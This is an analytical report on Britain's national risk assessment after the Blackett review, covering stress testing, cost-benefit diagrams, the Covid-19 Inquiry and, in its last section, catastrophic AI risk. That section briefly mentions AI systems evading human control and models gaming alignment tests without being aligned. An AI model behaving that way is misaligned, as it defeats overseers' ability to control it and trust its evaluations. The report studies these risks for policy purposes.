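Government has few chances to see its plans for a rare disaster used in a real emergency. Officials warned that an organisation may write a plan, consider the problem solved, and be surprised years later. They recommended regular exercises and suggested testing plans against real events that share some effects with the rare one. For example, a long power cut after an ordinary storm would show how well hospitals might manage after a solar storm.

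An exercise tests only the scenario that its designers choose, and they may well choose one they expect to handle. The Royal Academy of Engineering describes a method that avoids this, called "grim storytelling". Participants work through unfolding situations in which every option leads to a bad result, then discuss what they could have done differently. The academy recommends short, regular sessions so that people get used to deciding with incomplete information.

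In reverse stress testing, planners define a failure first, then look for the conditions that would cause it. Suppose a hospital has 48 hours of fuel for its generators, and a fuel tanker normally takes 12 hours to arrive. The hospital will lose power if the electricity supply is off for more than 48 hours and the tanker is more than 36 hours late. Planners can then ask what would cause both, such as a storm that brings down power lines and blocks roads, or a cyber attack on the grid that also stops fuel pumps from working.

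The method suits rare risks because planners can find the breaking point without knowing how likely any particular cause is. It also gives some protection against causes nobody has thought of, since more fuel helps in any long power cut. But ministers still need some idea of likelihood to decide whether the breaking point is acceptable. They also need to know how the hospital would fail, and a planner who thinks only about fuel will overlook a generator in a basement that floods.

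The European Central Bank (ECB) recently tried the method with 110 banks, in a reverse stress test on geopolitical risk. It published the results in July 2026, according to Banca d'Italia's *La BCE pubblica i risultati della prova di stress inversa* (2026). Karaca (2026) reported in *ECB'den Avrupa bankalarına kritik uyarı* that the banks could write scenarios involving war, cyber attack and broken supply chains, but had important gaps in risk management and crisis planning. The banks designed their own shocks, and Pielichata (2026), in *Crisis?*, found that some had concentrated mainly on tariffs. People who start from a failure and work backwards can still choose a familiar cause, so a British department that tested its own plans would need outsiders to propose some of the causes.

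### Designs that do not depend on the forecast

Engineers had designed the Fukushima plant for a tsunami of under six metres, and the one that hit it was about 14 metres high. The reactors had shut down after the earthquake, but nuclear fuel keeps giving off heat after a shutdown, and the pumps that carried the heat away needed electricity. The earthquake had cut the outside power supply and the wave flooded most of the backup generators, so fuel in three reactors melted.

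The Government Office for Science suggested a cooling system meant to keep such a plant safe even if its designers misjudged the wave. If the system lost power, heat would still pass into the Pacific by convection, without a pump, because warm water rises and cooler water takes its place. A higher sea wall, by contrast, would depend on a forecast of the wave's height and give little protection once water came over the top.

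Officials offered a second approach for hazards that develop slowly. Tunnel engineers often measure how the ground moves as they dig and change the design in response. This works only if there is enough time to act between the first evidence and the damage. The main wave reached Fukushima about 50 minutes after the earthquake, which was long enough to move people but not to rebuild a cooling system.

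The argument for passive cooling is sound, but Fukushima is a poor example of an inconceivable event. The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power, calculated in 2008 that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible, but had not built defences against one by 2011. The annex's demand that practitioners think through every possibility, "including the inconceivable", is also impossible to meet. Passive cooling has the advantage that engineers do not have to imagine every way the power might fail.

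Passive systems can have faults of their own, and adding one to an old reactor may be very expensive. Engineers can often get part of the benefit more cheaply, for instance by putting backup generators and their switchgear on higher ground. The panel meant its cost diagram to show whether a measure is worth its price.

### What the cost diagram leaves out

One line in the diagram shows the cost of repairing the damage as events become more severe, and the other shows the cost of protection. Officials wrote that protection stops being economically reasonable at the point where the lines cross.

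The diagram compares a cost that government will certainly pay with damage that may never happen. Suppose a flood would do £10 billion of damage and has a 1 in 200 chance of happening each year, and a barrier would last 20 years. The expected number of floods in that time is 20 × 1/200, or 0.1, so the expected loss is £1 billion. By the diagram alone, a £9.9 billion barrier would be worth building because it costs less than the damage from a flood. But that is almost ten times the expected loss, even if the barrier stops every flood. Discounting future losses at the Treasury's standard rate of 3.5 per cent a year lowers the expected loss to about £710 million, which widens the gap.

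The diagram can also lead officials to spend too little:

| Damage per event | Yearly chance | Expected events in 20 years | Expected loss | Most the diagram would justify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £10 billion | 1 in 200 | 0.1 | £1 billion | £10 billion |
| £10 billion | 1 in 20 | 1 | £10 billion | £10 billion |
| £100 million | 1 in 5 | 4 | £400 million | £100 million |

In the last row, an official using the diagram would reject a £200 million defence that prevents £400 million of damage. The diagram gives the right answer only when government expects exactly one event during the life of the defence. For the rare risks the panel was studying, the error is always towards spending too much.

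Officials attached several caveats to the diagram. A measure may leave some damage, or may reduce the damage from an event larger than the one it was built for. It may also have other benefits; for example, a structure strengthened against earthquakes may last longer. Both costs are hard to estimate in advance, one scenario will not suit every risk, and social, ethical and political considerations matter too. None of these caveats mentions probability, but officials had said on the same page that government might never use the protection it paid for, and had called for a cost-benefit analysis. The diagram is therefore best read as a careless illustration rather than the panel's considered method, though it would still badly mislead a reader who took it literally.

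### When should government pay more than the expected loss?

Government should sometimes pay more than £1 billion to prevent an expected loss of £1 billion. British safety law already requires employers to reduce a risk even when the cost exceeds the benefit, unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate. The review calls this principle ALARP, which stands for "as low as reasonably practicable", but mistakenly gives the last word as "possible".

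Very large losses justify paying more than the expected loss to prevent them, because money matters more to people who have little left. Suppose halving a country's income is equally bad whatever its starting income. To remove a 10 per cent chance of losing nine-tenths of its income, the country should be willing to give up about 21 per cent of that income, although the expected loss is 9 per cent. This adjustment hardly affects the flood example, since £10 billion is well under 1 per cent of Britain's yearly income.

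Irreversible harm is a stronger reason to act in advance. Government can repair a flooded town, but it cannot bring back an extinct species, and contaminated land may stay uninhabitable for decades. Renn therefore made reversibility one of his nine criteria. *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies* (Beckstead and Ord, 2014), published in an annual report by Walport as GCSA, argued that policymakers must take account of unlikely risks that could end humanity early. Repair costs are meaningless for such risks because nobody would be left to make the repairs.

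If government expects to learn more about a hazard, it may be worth paying extra now to avoid irreversible harm. But money spent on a barrier is also hard to recover, and is wasted if the hazard turns out to be minor. Irreversibility is therefore a reason for early protection when the harm would be harder to undo than the spending. It is also a reason for cheap temporary measures that allow time for research.

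The probability may be little more than a guess. According to the Foundation for Science and Technology, Spiegelhalter agreed at the Royal Society meeting in November 2010 that extreme risks of this kind were at the limits of science, and that the problem was putting numbers on them. Suppose 1 in 200 is only the middle of a wide range, and the true yearly chance is equally likely to be 1 in 20 or 1 in 2,000. The average is about 1 in 40, so the expected loss over 20 years is £5 billion, five times the original figure, and an official who used only the middle estimate would spend far too little.

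A cautious minister might plan for the higher of the two probabilities. At 1 in 20 a year, the expected loss is £10 billion, the same sum the diagram would justify. This is defensible for one terrible risk, but a government could not afford to do it for every risk, and it would spend the most on poorly understood hazards. It would be better to use the average probability for most risks, pay for research where the range is wide, and keep the higher figure for irreversible harm.

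Market prices offer little help with the hardest cases. Grünbichler (2026) argued in *The ECB’s geopolitical stress test needs a price* that only a market could show what insurance against a geopolitical shock should cost, and that no such market exists. Without one, ministers have to estimate the cost themselves.

They also have to decide whose budget the money comes from. Walport told the Lords committee that the NHS was really a "national disease service", whose daily work gave it little incentive to spend heavily on insurance against something that might never happen. Beddington suggested a separate fund for the risks in the register, allocated according to each risk's position on the matrix. A separate fund would protect this spending from a department's daily needs, but position on the matrix is the wrong basis for dividing it. Suppose £100 million would cut a £5 billion expected loss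 by 1 per cent, or a £1 billion expected loss by 20 per cent. The first measure would save £50 million and the second £200 million, so the smaller risk should get the money.

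## Which recommendations were carried out, and what did Covid-19 show?

The government does not appear to have published a progress report on the panel's eleven recommendations. Most of the evidence comes from ministers' statements, testimony to later inquiries and the few parts of the national assessment that are now public. Particular changes are also hard to credit to the panel, because the Commons committee had made several of the same proposals a few months earlier.

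### The promises of 2011

Francis Maude made the main promises in September 2011, four months before the review appeared. According to Hansard's *Scientific Advice (Emergencies)* (2011), he told MPs that officials had sent Beddington the draft NRA for that year, and that an independent scientific advice group would be in place in time for the 2012 edition. The 2011 edition would include a severe, gas-rich volcanic eruption, which could make the air toxic at ground level and at flying height, and a milder, ash-rich one, which was more likely. Maude reported only further work on space weather, including a study by the energy department, National Grid and the British Geological Survey of the danger to the electricity system.

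Officials followed up on both space weather and volcanic eruptions. They added space weather to the 2012 risk register, and the Met Office set up a 24-hour forecasting service for it. Walport told the Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning in 2020 that he had chaired a space weather exercise in July 2015, and that his interim successor had chaired one on a volcanic eruption two years later. He thought the electricity grid was quite well prepared by then, but he was still concerned about how airlines would handle a solar storm during a flight.

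Beddington told the same hearing that the flight rules for volcanic ash still had a basic fault. They depended on the density of the ash, but the damage to an engine also depends on how long the aircraft spends in it. Three hours in a thin cloud can put as much ash through an engine as one hour in a cloud three times as dense.

This is a fairly good record, but one of these hazards had already closed British airspace, and Beddington and the MPs had been pressing officials about the other. The record is therefore weak evidence of whether officials had become better at finding risks that nobody was pressing them about.

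A comprehensive list of rare, extreme events would have been a better test. Beddington's office had only begun one, and in 2020 he suggested that the Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science could compile it with help from many people. Two weeks earlier, a peer had asked Hargreaves whether somebody in government ought to be thinking about such risks. Hargreaves replied that it was more sensible for academics to consider some of the more extreme ones, and he did not name anyone in government responsible for them.

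### More scientists, but not enough outsiders

It is unclear what became of the independent group that Maude promised. The Natural Hazards Partnership did part of the job. It gives the Cabinet Office scientific and technical advice on natural hazards for the NRA, according to PreventionWeb's *The use of science in humanitarian emergencies and disasters*. Hargreaves told the Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning that by November 2020 expert review groups were also challenging departments' likelihood and impact scores. But his own unit managed these groups, so they were not independent of the people running the assessment.

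Scientific scrutiny clearly increased inside government. In a letter shown to the UK COVID-19 Inquiry, Walport told the Prime Minister, David Cameron, in October 2013 that he was happy to recommend approval of that year's NRA. He had also asked for scientific briefing papers on every risk in the highest priority group. This was close to the scientific sign-off the MPs had wanted in 2011.

But Sir Patrick Vallance, Walport's successor as GCSA, told the Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning in June 2021 that the chief scientific advisers had raised several concerns in 2019, too late to influence that year's edition of the risk assessment. At the time of the Blackett review, officials revised the NRA every year, so a scientist who missed one deadline could try again a year later. After 2019, the next edition did not appear until 2022.

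Hargreaves said three sets of experts could challenge a risk score: those whom departments consulted, those in his unit's review groups, and the chief scientific advisers' own contacts. He also admitted that officials who set up a committee may choose people they know or who share their views. Nine years after the panel had asked for greater use of outside experts, he said that finding a way to bring in independent challenge was "probably our highest priority for the next round".

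Three sets of reviewers are much better than one only if they think differently. Suppose each set has a 50 per cent chance of missing a mistaken assumption. If they judge independently, all three will miss it one time in eight. If they all learned it from the same colleagues, all three will miss it about half the time, as a single set would.

Lord Triesman, a committee member, said that academics who specialised in risk found it very hard to challenge anything. Gideon Henderson, chief scientific adviser at the environment department, said he did not know why, since people could email him and sometimes did. But scientists who cannot read the full assessment will not know which of its assumptions to challenge.

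### Prevention, money and behaviour

Government made less progress on other recommendations. The panel had wanted it to balance its resources well and check whether its precautions worked. In his 2013 letter, Walport complained that departments used the NRA fairly effectively to handle emergencies and clear up afterwards, but inconsistently to prevent them. He had found that copies were locked in departmental safes most of the time. He raised prevention again with the Cabinet Office in June and October 2014, and told the Inquiry in 2023 that he was "beginning to sound like a broken record".

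The Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure studied the effects of malicious threats in detail and then advised the companies that owned power stations, railways and similar sites. Walport wanted somebody to do the same for natural hazards. He doubted that the Civil Contingencies Secretariat could do it, because its small staff spent most of their time on emergencies that had already begun. Many of them also came from security work, so he thought they paid more attention to attackers than to natural hazards.

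In the same letter he asked that future editions include a behavioural science viewpoint, for example on how people react to an evacuation. Ten years later he thought the assessments had probably not included enough of this. Behavioural scientists did help during emergencies. During the Ebola outbreak in West Africa, an anthropologist advising SAGE helped to explain how mourners caught the disease by touching the bodies of the dead. The MPs had complained in 2011 that government turned to science mainly once an emergency had begun, and this still seems to have been true of behavioural science.

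The three chief scientists disagreed about how the assessment should affect spending. Beddington wanted a separate fund allocated by position on the risk matrix, and Walport wanted the assessment to guide investment. Vallance said that it should not determine funding, because a risk's coloured box could misdirect ministers' attention. Hargreaves said that departments cited the assessment when they asked the Treasury for money, but that it was only one argument among many. Without formal audits of departments' plans, government could hardly have carried out recommendation 4 in every department.

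The two-year outlook of the 2019 assessment made long-term spending harder to justify. Lord Rees asked Hargreaves why government had not stored enough protective clothing for a pandemic, since it can last for ten years or more. If a pandemic had a 5 per cent chance of starting in any year, the chance of needing the clothing would be about 10 per cent over two years but 40 per cent over ten. Hargreaves replied that a shorter period allowed a more detailed account of each risk, and that departments were free to plan further ahead. Vallance said that a two-year outlook gives "the wrong answer" for pandemics.

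### What the engineers and the Lords wanted changed

The concerns raised too late in 2019 led to the Royal Academy of Engineering's review of the method two years later. Vallance said the chief scientific advisers had identified two problems. One was how a single failure, such as the loss of the whole electricity supply, causes others. The other was that the risk matrix put malicious and accidental risks together, although departments scored them differently, and put sudden events alongside ones that build up slowly.

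The Blackett panel had already asked the Cabinet Office to consider linked and compounding risks. Beddington recalled that in his time the chief scientific advisers had examined chains of failures in detail among themselves. If so, either that work did not get into the method or officials lost it afterwards. The second is plausible because Beddington relied on weekly meetings with the other advisers, and such meetings can stop when their organiser leaves. Outsiders cannot check because they have not seen the full assessments from those years.

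The academy's review, which recommended a range of scenarios for each risk, was not fully independent. Henderson and the Home Office's chief scientific adviser sat on the board overseeing it and suggested experts for the engineers to consult. In its reply to the Lords committee, the UK government called the review "semi-independent". This arrangement probably made the proposals more practical, but it probably also made the engineers less likely to question whether the Cabinet Office should run the assessment.

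In December 2021 the Lords committee criticised the secrecy of the government's risk assessment system and proposed an independent Office for Preparedness and Resilience, led by a government chief risk officer. Ministers replied in 2022 that the assessment's single, consistent method was a strength, but accepted that officials could improve how they assessed risks, involved other people and shared the results. Several hundred people, including academics, had contributed to the government's own review of the method. Most of the groups that ministers listed were public bodies, however, so the number of contributors is a poor guide to how much independent challenge officials received.

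### Groupthink and the two disease plans

The Covid-19 Inquiry was more critical in July 2024. It found that scientific advisers had too little freedom to express different views, that groupthink often undermined their advice, and that ministers did not challenge it enough. It recommended that the UK government and the devolved administrations use red teams from outside government and the civil service to test the evidence, policies and advice behind their preparations for emergencies that affect the whole of society.

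Two officials remembered the scientific advice differently. Hargreaves said there had been "absolute consensus" that influenza was the pandemic to plan for, and that officials had not ignored any significant minority who warned about coronaviruses. Walport told the same committee that scientists had given plenty of advice about other infections. The government had set up an advisory group on new respiratory viruses, which began work in 2015, and had paid for research on a MERS vaccine. Scientists in Oxford later adapted that work to make the Oxford/AstraZeneca vaccine.

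Both accounts may be right. Scientists warned about new viruses in general, and government acted on the warnings by funding research. But nobody seems to have used them to get a coronavirus pandemic included in the assessment. The failure was therefore partly organisational, since government had the relevant knowledge but did not use it in the document that guided emergency planners.

Walport thought scientists were more resistant to groupthink than most people because they are trained to be sceptical. He said the best protection was a department that welcomed challenge, and that not every department did. His confidence in scientists is hard to reconcile with the consensus that Hargreaves described. A group can argue fiercely about how many people influenza would kill without asking whether the next pandemic will be influenza.

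The 2016 NRA shows that better labelling did not solve the problem either. Officials gave each of its two disease risks a confidence rating, much as medical reviewers do under GRADE, and drew arrows on the matrix to show a range. The Blackett panel had recommended this kind of supplementary approach, although there is no public evidence that officials got the idea from the review. Officials had high confidence in the influenza assessment but low confidence in the one for emerging infectious diseases, because they had so little knowledge to base it on.

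The low confidence rating was fair, but it does not seem to have led to different plans. Suppose officials had thought there was a 1 in 20 chance that a new disease would spread widely and kill 200,000 people, and had otherwise expected 200 deaths. The average toll would have been about 10,200, roughly 50 times the figure in the 2014 and 2019 scenarios. Low confidence in a moderate estimate is most worrying when the estimate could be much too low, and the assessment had no rule for what a department should do in that case.

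Walport told the Inquiry that if a new disease became a pandemic, planners would in effect go back to the influenza page. But Hargreaves said that the influenza plans assumed people would spread the virus only when they had symptoms, and that a vaccine would arrive within four to six months. The first assumption was doubtful even for influenza, because people can pass it on shortly before they fall ill. Planners had never regarded lockdowns and border closures as an appropriate response.

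### Between the assessment and the plans

A correct risk assessment would not have been enough to prepare Britain for the pandemic. The Inquiry found that officials had failed to connect their assessment of risk properly to strategy and planning. Pandemic influenza had been at the top of the list of risks for years, yet Walport said that Britain was quite well prepared scientifically but not operationally. He blamed a long decline in public health, including the loss of local laboratories for infectious disease testing. The panel's advice on assessing risks better could have done little about that decline.

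Exercises tested only part of what government would need. Exercise Cygnus, the main rehearsal for an influenza pandemic, was planned for October 2014. Officials held the part for scientific advisers that year but postponed the main exercise until 2016 because of the Ebola outbreak. It dealt largely with how the NHS would cope with very large numbers of patients and deaths. Walport later argued for many small discussions of different scenarios, because national exercises cost too much to hold often.

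Covid-19 also exposed a gap in the advice on warning systems. The panel had asked departments to watch for early signs of a risk, but these are of little use to a department that cannot follow what happens next. Vallance said that at the start of the pandemic his colleagues had enormous difficulty getting the data they needed to understand what was happening. He then asked for a data plan for every risk on the register. Each plan would set out what information an emergency would require, who owned it, how it would reach the people who needed it, whether different datasets could be combined, and who would analyse them.

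The Inquiry also criticised officials for paying too little attention to how one risk sets off another. Britain was partly lucky in this respect, because supply lines held up, as Walport said in 2020. He warned in 2023 that a more serious pandemic could have kept enough people off work for national infrastructure to collapse. Much of the wider damage in 2020 came from lockdown and other countermeasures, so planners have to include the government's own response when they assess how one risk leads to another.

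### How the review was used in evidence

The Blackett review played only a small part in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. The Inquiry's *INQ000022709_0007* (2024) is a one-page extract from the review, published as part of the Inquiry's work on political decisions during the pandemic. The page contains the Government Office for Science's executive summary and first five recommendations. It leaves out the four recommendations addressed to the Cabinet Office, including those on expert scrutiny of the NRA and on linked risks.

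Covid-19 Bereaved Families for Justice's *M1 Closing Submissions* (2023) cited the extract in support of building expert advice and scrutiny into the risk assessment, with a formal role for a standing scientific committee on pandemics. The extract supports expert advice and scrutiny in general, but not the committee. Recommendation 8 in the full review, which the Inquiry published separately, would have been a closer match. The submissions also asked for a red team mechanism but cited other evidence for it, even though the Blackett panel had suggested red teams in 2011.

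When Walport gave evidence on 21 June 2023, he and the Inquiry's lawyer discussed at length how to improve the assessment, but neither mentioned the review. He had taken over from Beddington only 15 months after it appeared, so if it had become the standard guide to improving the assessment, one of them would probably have brought it up. The review may still have influenced him, since an official can follow advice without remembering where it came from.

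### Ignored, or too vague to matter?

One explanation for this record is that the panel gave sound advice and government did not follow it. This best fits the recommendation to use near misses to test existing plans, since officials do not appear to have asked how the influenza plans would have coped if SARS had been harder to contain. It also fits the recommendation on outside challenge, which was still a future priority in 2020.

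The other explanation is that the recommendations were too general to change decisions. A department can comply with terms such as "greater use", "strengthen" and "consider" without changing any scores. The recommendation for expert scrutiny of the NRA is the best test of this explanation, because government acted on it more than on most of the others. The GCSA recommended approval of the 2013 assessment and co-signed the foreword to the 2016 one, and experts supported the influenza scenario, but the gap between the two disease scenarios remained. In 2023 Walport still called the influenza scenario perfectly reasonable, but said it was one of about 500 that officials could have written.

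The second explanation accounts for more of what happened, because officials followed much of the advice on scrutiny and still missed the mistake. A more specific rule might have worked better. For example, whenever officials have low confidence in an estimate and the true harm could be catastrophic, they could be required to also write a scenario for the catastrophic case. In 2016 that rule would have required the health department to describe a pandemic of a new disease other than influenza.

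Such a rule is easy to write in hindsight, and the panel could not have drafted one for every mistake. But it could have said what should happen when experts disagree or know very little. It could also have recommended red teams, which it covered only in a short paragraph and which the Inquiry recommended 13 years later.

### What had changed by late 2026

The government has changed its organisation more than its method of challenge. In its January 2025 response to the Inquiry, the UK government said that a COBR Unit (named after the government's crisis committee) and a Resilience Directorate now do the Civil Contingencies Secretariat's work. It had also appointed a Head of Resilience. This split helps address Walport's complaint that staff who handle emergencies never have time for prevention. He had also wanted more attention from ministers. In 2023 Oliver Dowden, then Deputy Prime Minister,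 told the Inquiry that he chaired a new resilience committee, which focused more than its predecessor on preventing risks from materialising.

The main proposals and the government's actions compare as follows:

| Proposal | Who made it | What government did |
|---|---|---|
| An independent body to oversee preparedness | Lords committee, Covid-19 Inquiry | Put the new units and the Head of Resilience inside the Cabinet Office |
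| Cabinet Office leadership, instead of a lead department, for emergencies affecting the whole of society | Covid-19 Inquiry | Kept lead departments but gave the Cabinet Office a larger role |
| Red teams from outside government | Covid-19 Inquiry | Reported greater external challenge in its review of the assessment |
| More attention to linked risks | Blackett panel, chief scientific advisers, Covid-19 Inquiry | Included eight linked scenarios in the 2026 register |
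| An outlook longer than two years | Lord Rees, Vallance | Adopted five years for accidents and natural hazards, but kept two for malicious attacks |

The UK government's *Module 1 Implementation Update*, from July 2025, describes some of the Cabinet Office's larger role. The Cabinet Office co-chairs the boards that oversee some risks, and ministers on the resilience committee settle problems that the boards cannot. This should help with risks that fall between departments, but it may also blur responsibility, because a department and the Cabinet Office can each assume that the other is dealing with a weakness. In the same month the government published its Resilience Action Plan, which it cited again in its response to the Inquiry's second report.

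The linked scenarios in the 2026 register are the clearest progress on recommendation 11, and disease X has replaced pandemic influenza as the main pandemic scenario. The Inquiry wanted red teams and an independent body to notice mistaken assumptions, but neither change is evidence that officials are now more likely to notice the next one.

An independent body could publish an unwelcome finding without a minister's permission, which a unit inside the Cabinet Office cannot do. Ministers can reasonably object that they, not an outside body, have to answer to Parliament for the money. But the body the Inquiry proposed would have given advice and made recommendations, leaving spending decisions to ministers.

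Outsiders still cannot tell how much difference expert challenge makes. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) released pages from one combined assessment. The contents list gives about a page each to "methodological challenges" and "risks under review", but most of the rest of the assessment remains secret. The bereaved families' lawyers proposed attaching the expert advice to each assessment, with the experts' names and a date for reviewing it. For risks too sensitive for that, officials could at least publish how many scores the experts disputed and how many the departments then changed, since those numbers would reveal nothing useful to an attacker.

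## How far does the review help in assessing catastrophic risk from AI?

The Blackett review does not mention artificial intelligence (AI). AI entered British thinking about national risk through other sources, beginning with the chapter Beckstead and Ord wrote for Walport's 2014 annual report. Ministers have since included AI in the government's risk documents. Applying the panel's recommendations to AI companies and their models is an extrapolation, because the panel had volcanoes, storms and industrial accidents in mind. Some of its advice applies to AI much better than the rest.

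### Beckstead and Ord's case for watching AI

Beckstead and Ord, both then at Oxford, argued that technology is more likely than nature to end humanity early. They judged the natural risk by how long humans have already lasted, about 2,000 centuries. If natural disasters had a 1 in 500 chance of wiping people out in each century, the chance of surviving that long would have been only 1.8 per cent, so the real risk is probably lower. They repeated the calculation for *Homo erectus*, which survived for about 18,000 centuries, using a risk of 1 in 5,000 per century. They put both chances of survival below 2 per cent. The second is in fact 2.7 per cent, but the error does not affect their argument.

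Nobody can do the same calculation for a technology that does not exist yet, so for AI Beckstead and Ord used a 2012 survey by Müller and Bostrom. It asked the 100 most-cited AI researchers about a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The 29 who replied gave a median 50 per cent chance of such a machine by 2050. They put the chance that its overall effect would be "extremely bad", meaning an existential catastrophe, at 8 per cent.

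Beckstead and Ord describe the figures for good and bad effects as medians, but the five figures add up to exactly 100 per cent, as averages always do and medians usually do not. The 8 per cent may therefore be an average. If it is, the average for the whole group would be 2.3 per cent even if all 71 researchers who did not reply thought the chance was zero. This is more than 400 times the NRA's old floor of 1 in 20,000 over five years, although the survey's figure has no time limit and applies only if somebody builds the machine.

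Beckstead and Ord warned readers not to take the survey at face value, because AI researchers are experts in building AI, not in forecasting its effects on society, and because predictions about AI have a mixed record. They compared the survey with a 2009 meeting of about 20 leading AI researchers, where one group discussed whether people might lose control of intelligent machines. That group was sceptical and wanted to tell the public that this was unlikely. Beckstead and Ord objected that the group had neither explained its scepticism nor invited anyone who was worried.

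The 2009 meeting resembles a problem the Blackett panel identified, in which specialists dismiss a possibility outside their comfort zone. The group may have been right about the odds, but it never gave its reasons, so outsiders could not check them. Beckstead and Ord concluded that government could not rule out a genuine danger and should include the long-term risks of AI in its horizon scanning.

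### AI in the national registers from 2023 to 2026

The government now divides national risks into acute risks, which are sudden events that need an emergency response, and chronic risks, which cause damage over many years. In the 2023 National Risk Register, officials accepted that AI posed both kinds but included no AI risk among the acute ones. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank, criticised the omission in its *Response to the National Risk Register 2023* (2023). Its examples of acute harm were accidents, cyber attacks and disinformation that AI could make worse. CLTR also wanted the government's separate work on chronic risks to include extreme ones and to look 15 to 25 years ahead.

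That work appeared in July 2025 as the UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*. It covers 26 risks, including "impacts from use and capability of artificial intelligence". Officials thought probabilistic methods were less suited to long-running problems, so they used literature reviews, workshops on possible futures, and maps of how the risks affect one another. The AI chapter covers biased decisions, lost jobs, disinformation, an arms race between countries, and the help AI could give to fraudsters, hackers and designers of biological weapons. It includes the possibility that AI will advance faster than safety measures, but not that people will lose control of an AI system.

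Other parts of government were already considering that possibility. The House of Lords Library reports that in October 2025 Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, included autonomous systems that might evade human control among potential future risks. The Library called the likelihood and impact uncertain. In February 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether the next register would include loss of control. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, did not answer directly. He replied that the 2025 register already referred to AI as a chronic risk, and that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had its own AI risk register, which included loss-of-control scenarios (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In March Kanishka Narayan, a minister in that department, wrote that many experts took the possibility seriously (Parallel Parliament).

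The UK government still treats AI as a chronic risk in the guide to the 2026 register, and its list of the most significant risks has no entry for loss of control over AI. AI appears mainly as something that makes other dangers worse, for instance by automating cyber attacks. That edition added seven risks, including a range of cyber threats (Defence Online, 2026). Officials also introduced a useful requirement that departments show how chronic risks such as AI interact with their acute risks whenever they update the latter.

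This is close to what the Blackett panel wanted for linked risks, but the results may be hard to see on a matrix. Suppose ten unrelated malicious attacks each have a 1.5 per cent chance of happening within two years. If AI doubles each chance to 3 per cent, all ten attacks stay in the same likelihood band (1 to 5 per cent), but the chance that at least one happens rises from 14 to 26 per cent. Officials would need to add up AI's effects across the whole register to notice this.

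The rule also covers AI only as an influence on risks already listed. An AI system that acts against its developers' wishes is a separate hazard, and a department cannot assess it by adding a paragraph to the entry on cyber attacks.

### Would loss of control pass the entry tests?

Under the 2019 rules, anyone who proposed a hazard had to produce evidence that it had at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring in the next year. Loss of control over AI has never caused a catastrophe, so that evidence cannot come from the historical record. It cannot yet come from measurement either. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, describes the science as nascent, with no settled way to measure whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, which are meant to show whether a model behaves as its developers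 intend, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests.

Cotra also writes that it is hard to set a confident upper limit on the risk even a few months ahead. Given this uncertainty, loss of control stays off the main list if the proposer has to show that the chance is above 1 in 100,000, but goes on if an official who wants to leave it out has to show that the chance is below that. The second rule is better for a possible catastrophe, provided that the proposer can describe how it would happen. Without that condition, officials would have to include every disaster that nobody can disprove.

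A misbehaving AI system is also hard to place in the register, which assesses accidents and natural hazards over five years and malicious attacks over two. Like an accident, it can cause harm that nobody intended, but it may react to countermeasures, and its abilities may change faster than an attacker's. Officials could assess this risk over both periods and update the assessment more often than those for other risks.

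### What experts and forecasters estimate

Later surveys have reached many more researchers than the one in 2012. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. One group was asked how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and the median answer was 5 per cent. Another group was asked how likely the same outcome was to happen because humans could not control AI, and the median was 10 per cent. Loss of control is one way for the outcome to happen, so it cannot be more likely than the outcome itself. The wording of the question evidently affects the answer a great deal.

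In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, ran a tournament to get more careful estimates, and it published the results in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). The 169 participants included specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting shorter-term events. They made forecasts, exchanged arguments and could revise their forecasts. The median AI specialist gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. The arguments did little to narrow the gap between the two groups.

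Cooke's method would settle such a disagreement by scoring both groups on questions with known answers. The institute did something similar in 2025, once enough of the tournament's short-term questions had been resolved. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, and more accurate participants did not hold systematically different views about extinction. Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve. The specialists' median date for AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2035. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

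This record is a reason to expect powerful systems sooner than the forecasters did. It does not show how dangerous those systems would be, which is a separate question. The table below keeps the two apart. It uses invented probabilities, assumes that any catastrophe would follow quickly, and shows the resulting chance of a catastrophe within five years:

| Chance of catastrophe if somebody builds a much more powerful system | 10% chance of building it within five years | 50% chance of building it within five years |
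|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 8% | 0.8% | 4% |
| 90% | 9% | 45% |

Thoughtful people hold views close to each of these rows, and the six results cover all five likelihood bands in the 2026 register. A single point on the matrix would therefore be almost meaningless. A pale bar across the whole width would represent this uncertainty better, and it would show ministers that more research into the danger is worth paying for.

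Estimates are more useful when forecasters consider one route to disaster and state the conditions they assume. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about human-caused epidemics, accidental or deliberate, that kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the chance at 0.3 per cent a year. The median estimate rose to 1.5 per cent on the assumption that AI could match a team of leading virologists at solving laboratory problems. It fell back to 0.4 per cent when the experts also assumed safeguards on AI models and compulsory checks on orders of synthetic DNA.

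Over two years, those figures become about 0.6, 3 and 0.8 per cent. The new ability would therefore move such an epidemic up one likelihood band, and the safeguards would move it back. This is the kind of probabilistic analysis the panel wanted in recommendation 5, because it lets ministers see what a precaution would achieve. The numbers are still judgements, and the forecasters again underestimated the pace of progress. Most of the experts did not expect AI to reach that standard until after 2030, but tests suggested that a model had already reached it by spring 2025.

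### Outside challenge when developers hold the evidence

Volcanologists can gather their own evidence about volcanoes, but the companies that build AI systems hold most of the evidence about those systems' dangers. In August 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published its *Risk Report*, a long assessment of the risks from its own systems. The report states its main claims in words rather than numbers. For example, the company considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe misalignment (harmful aims or tendencies) that pervades their behaviour and has gone undetected.

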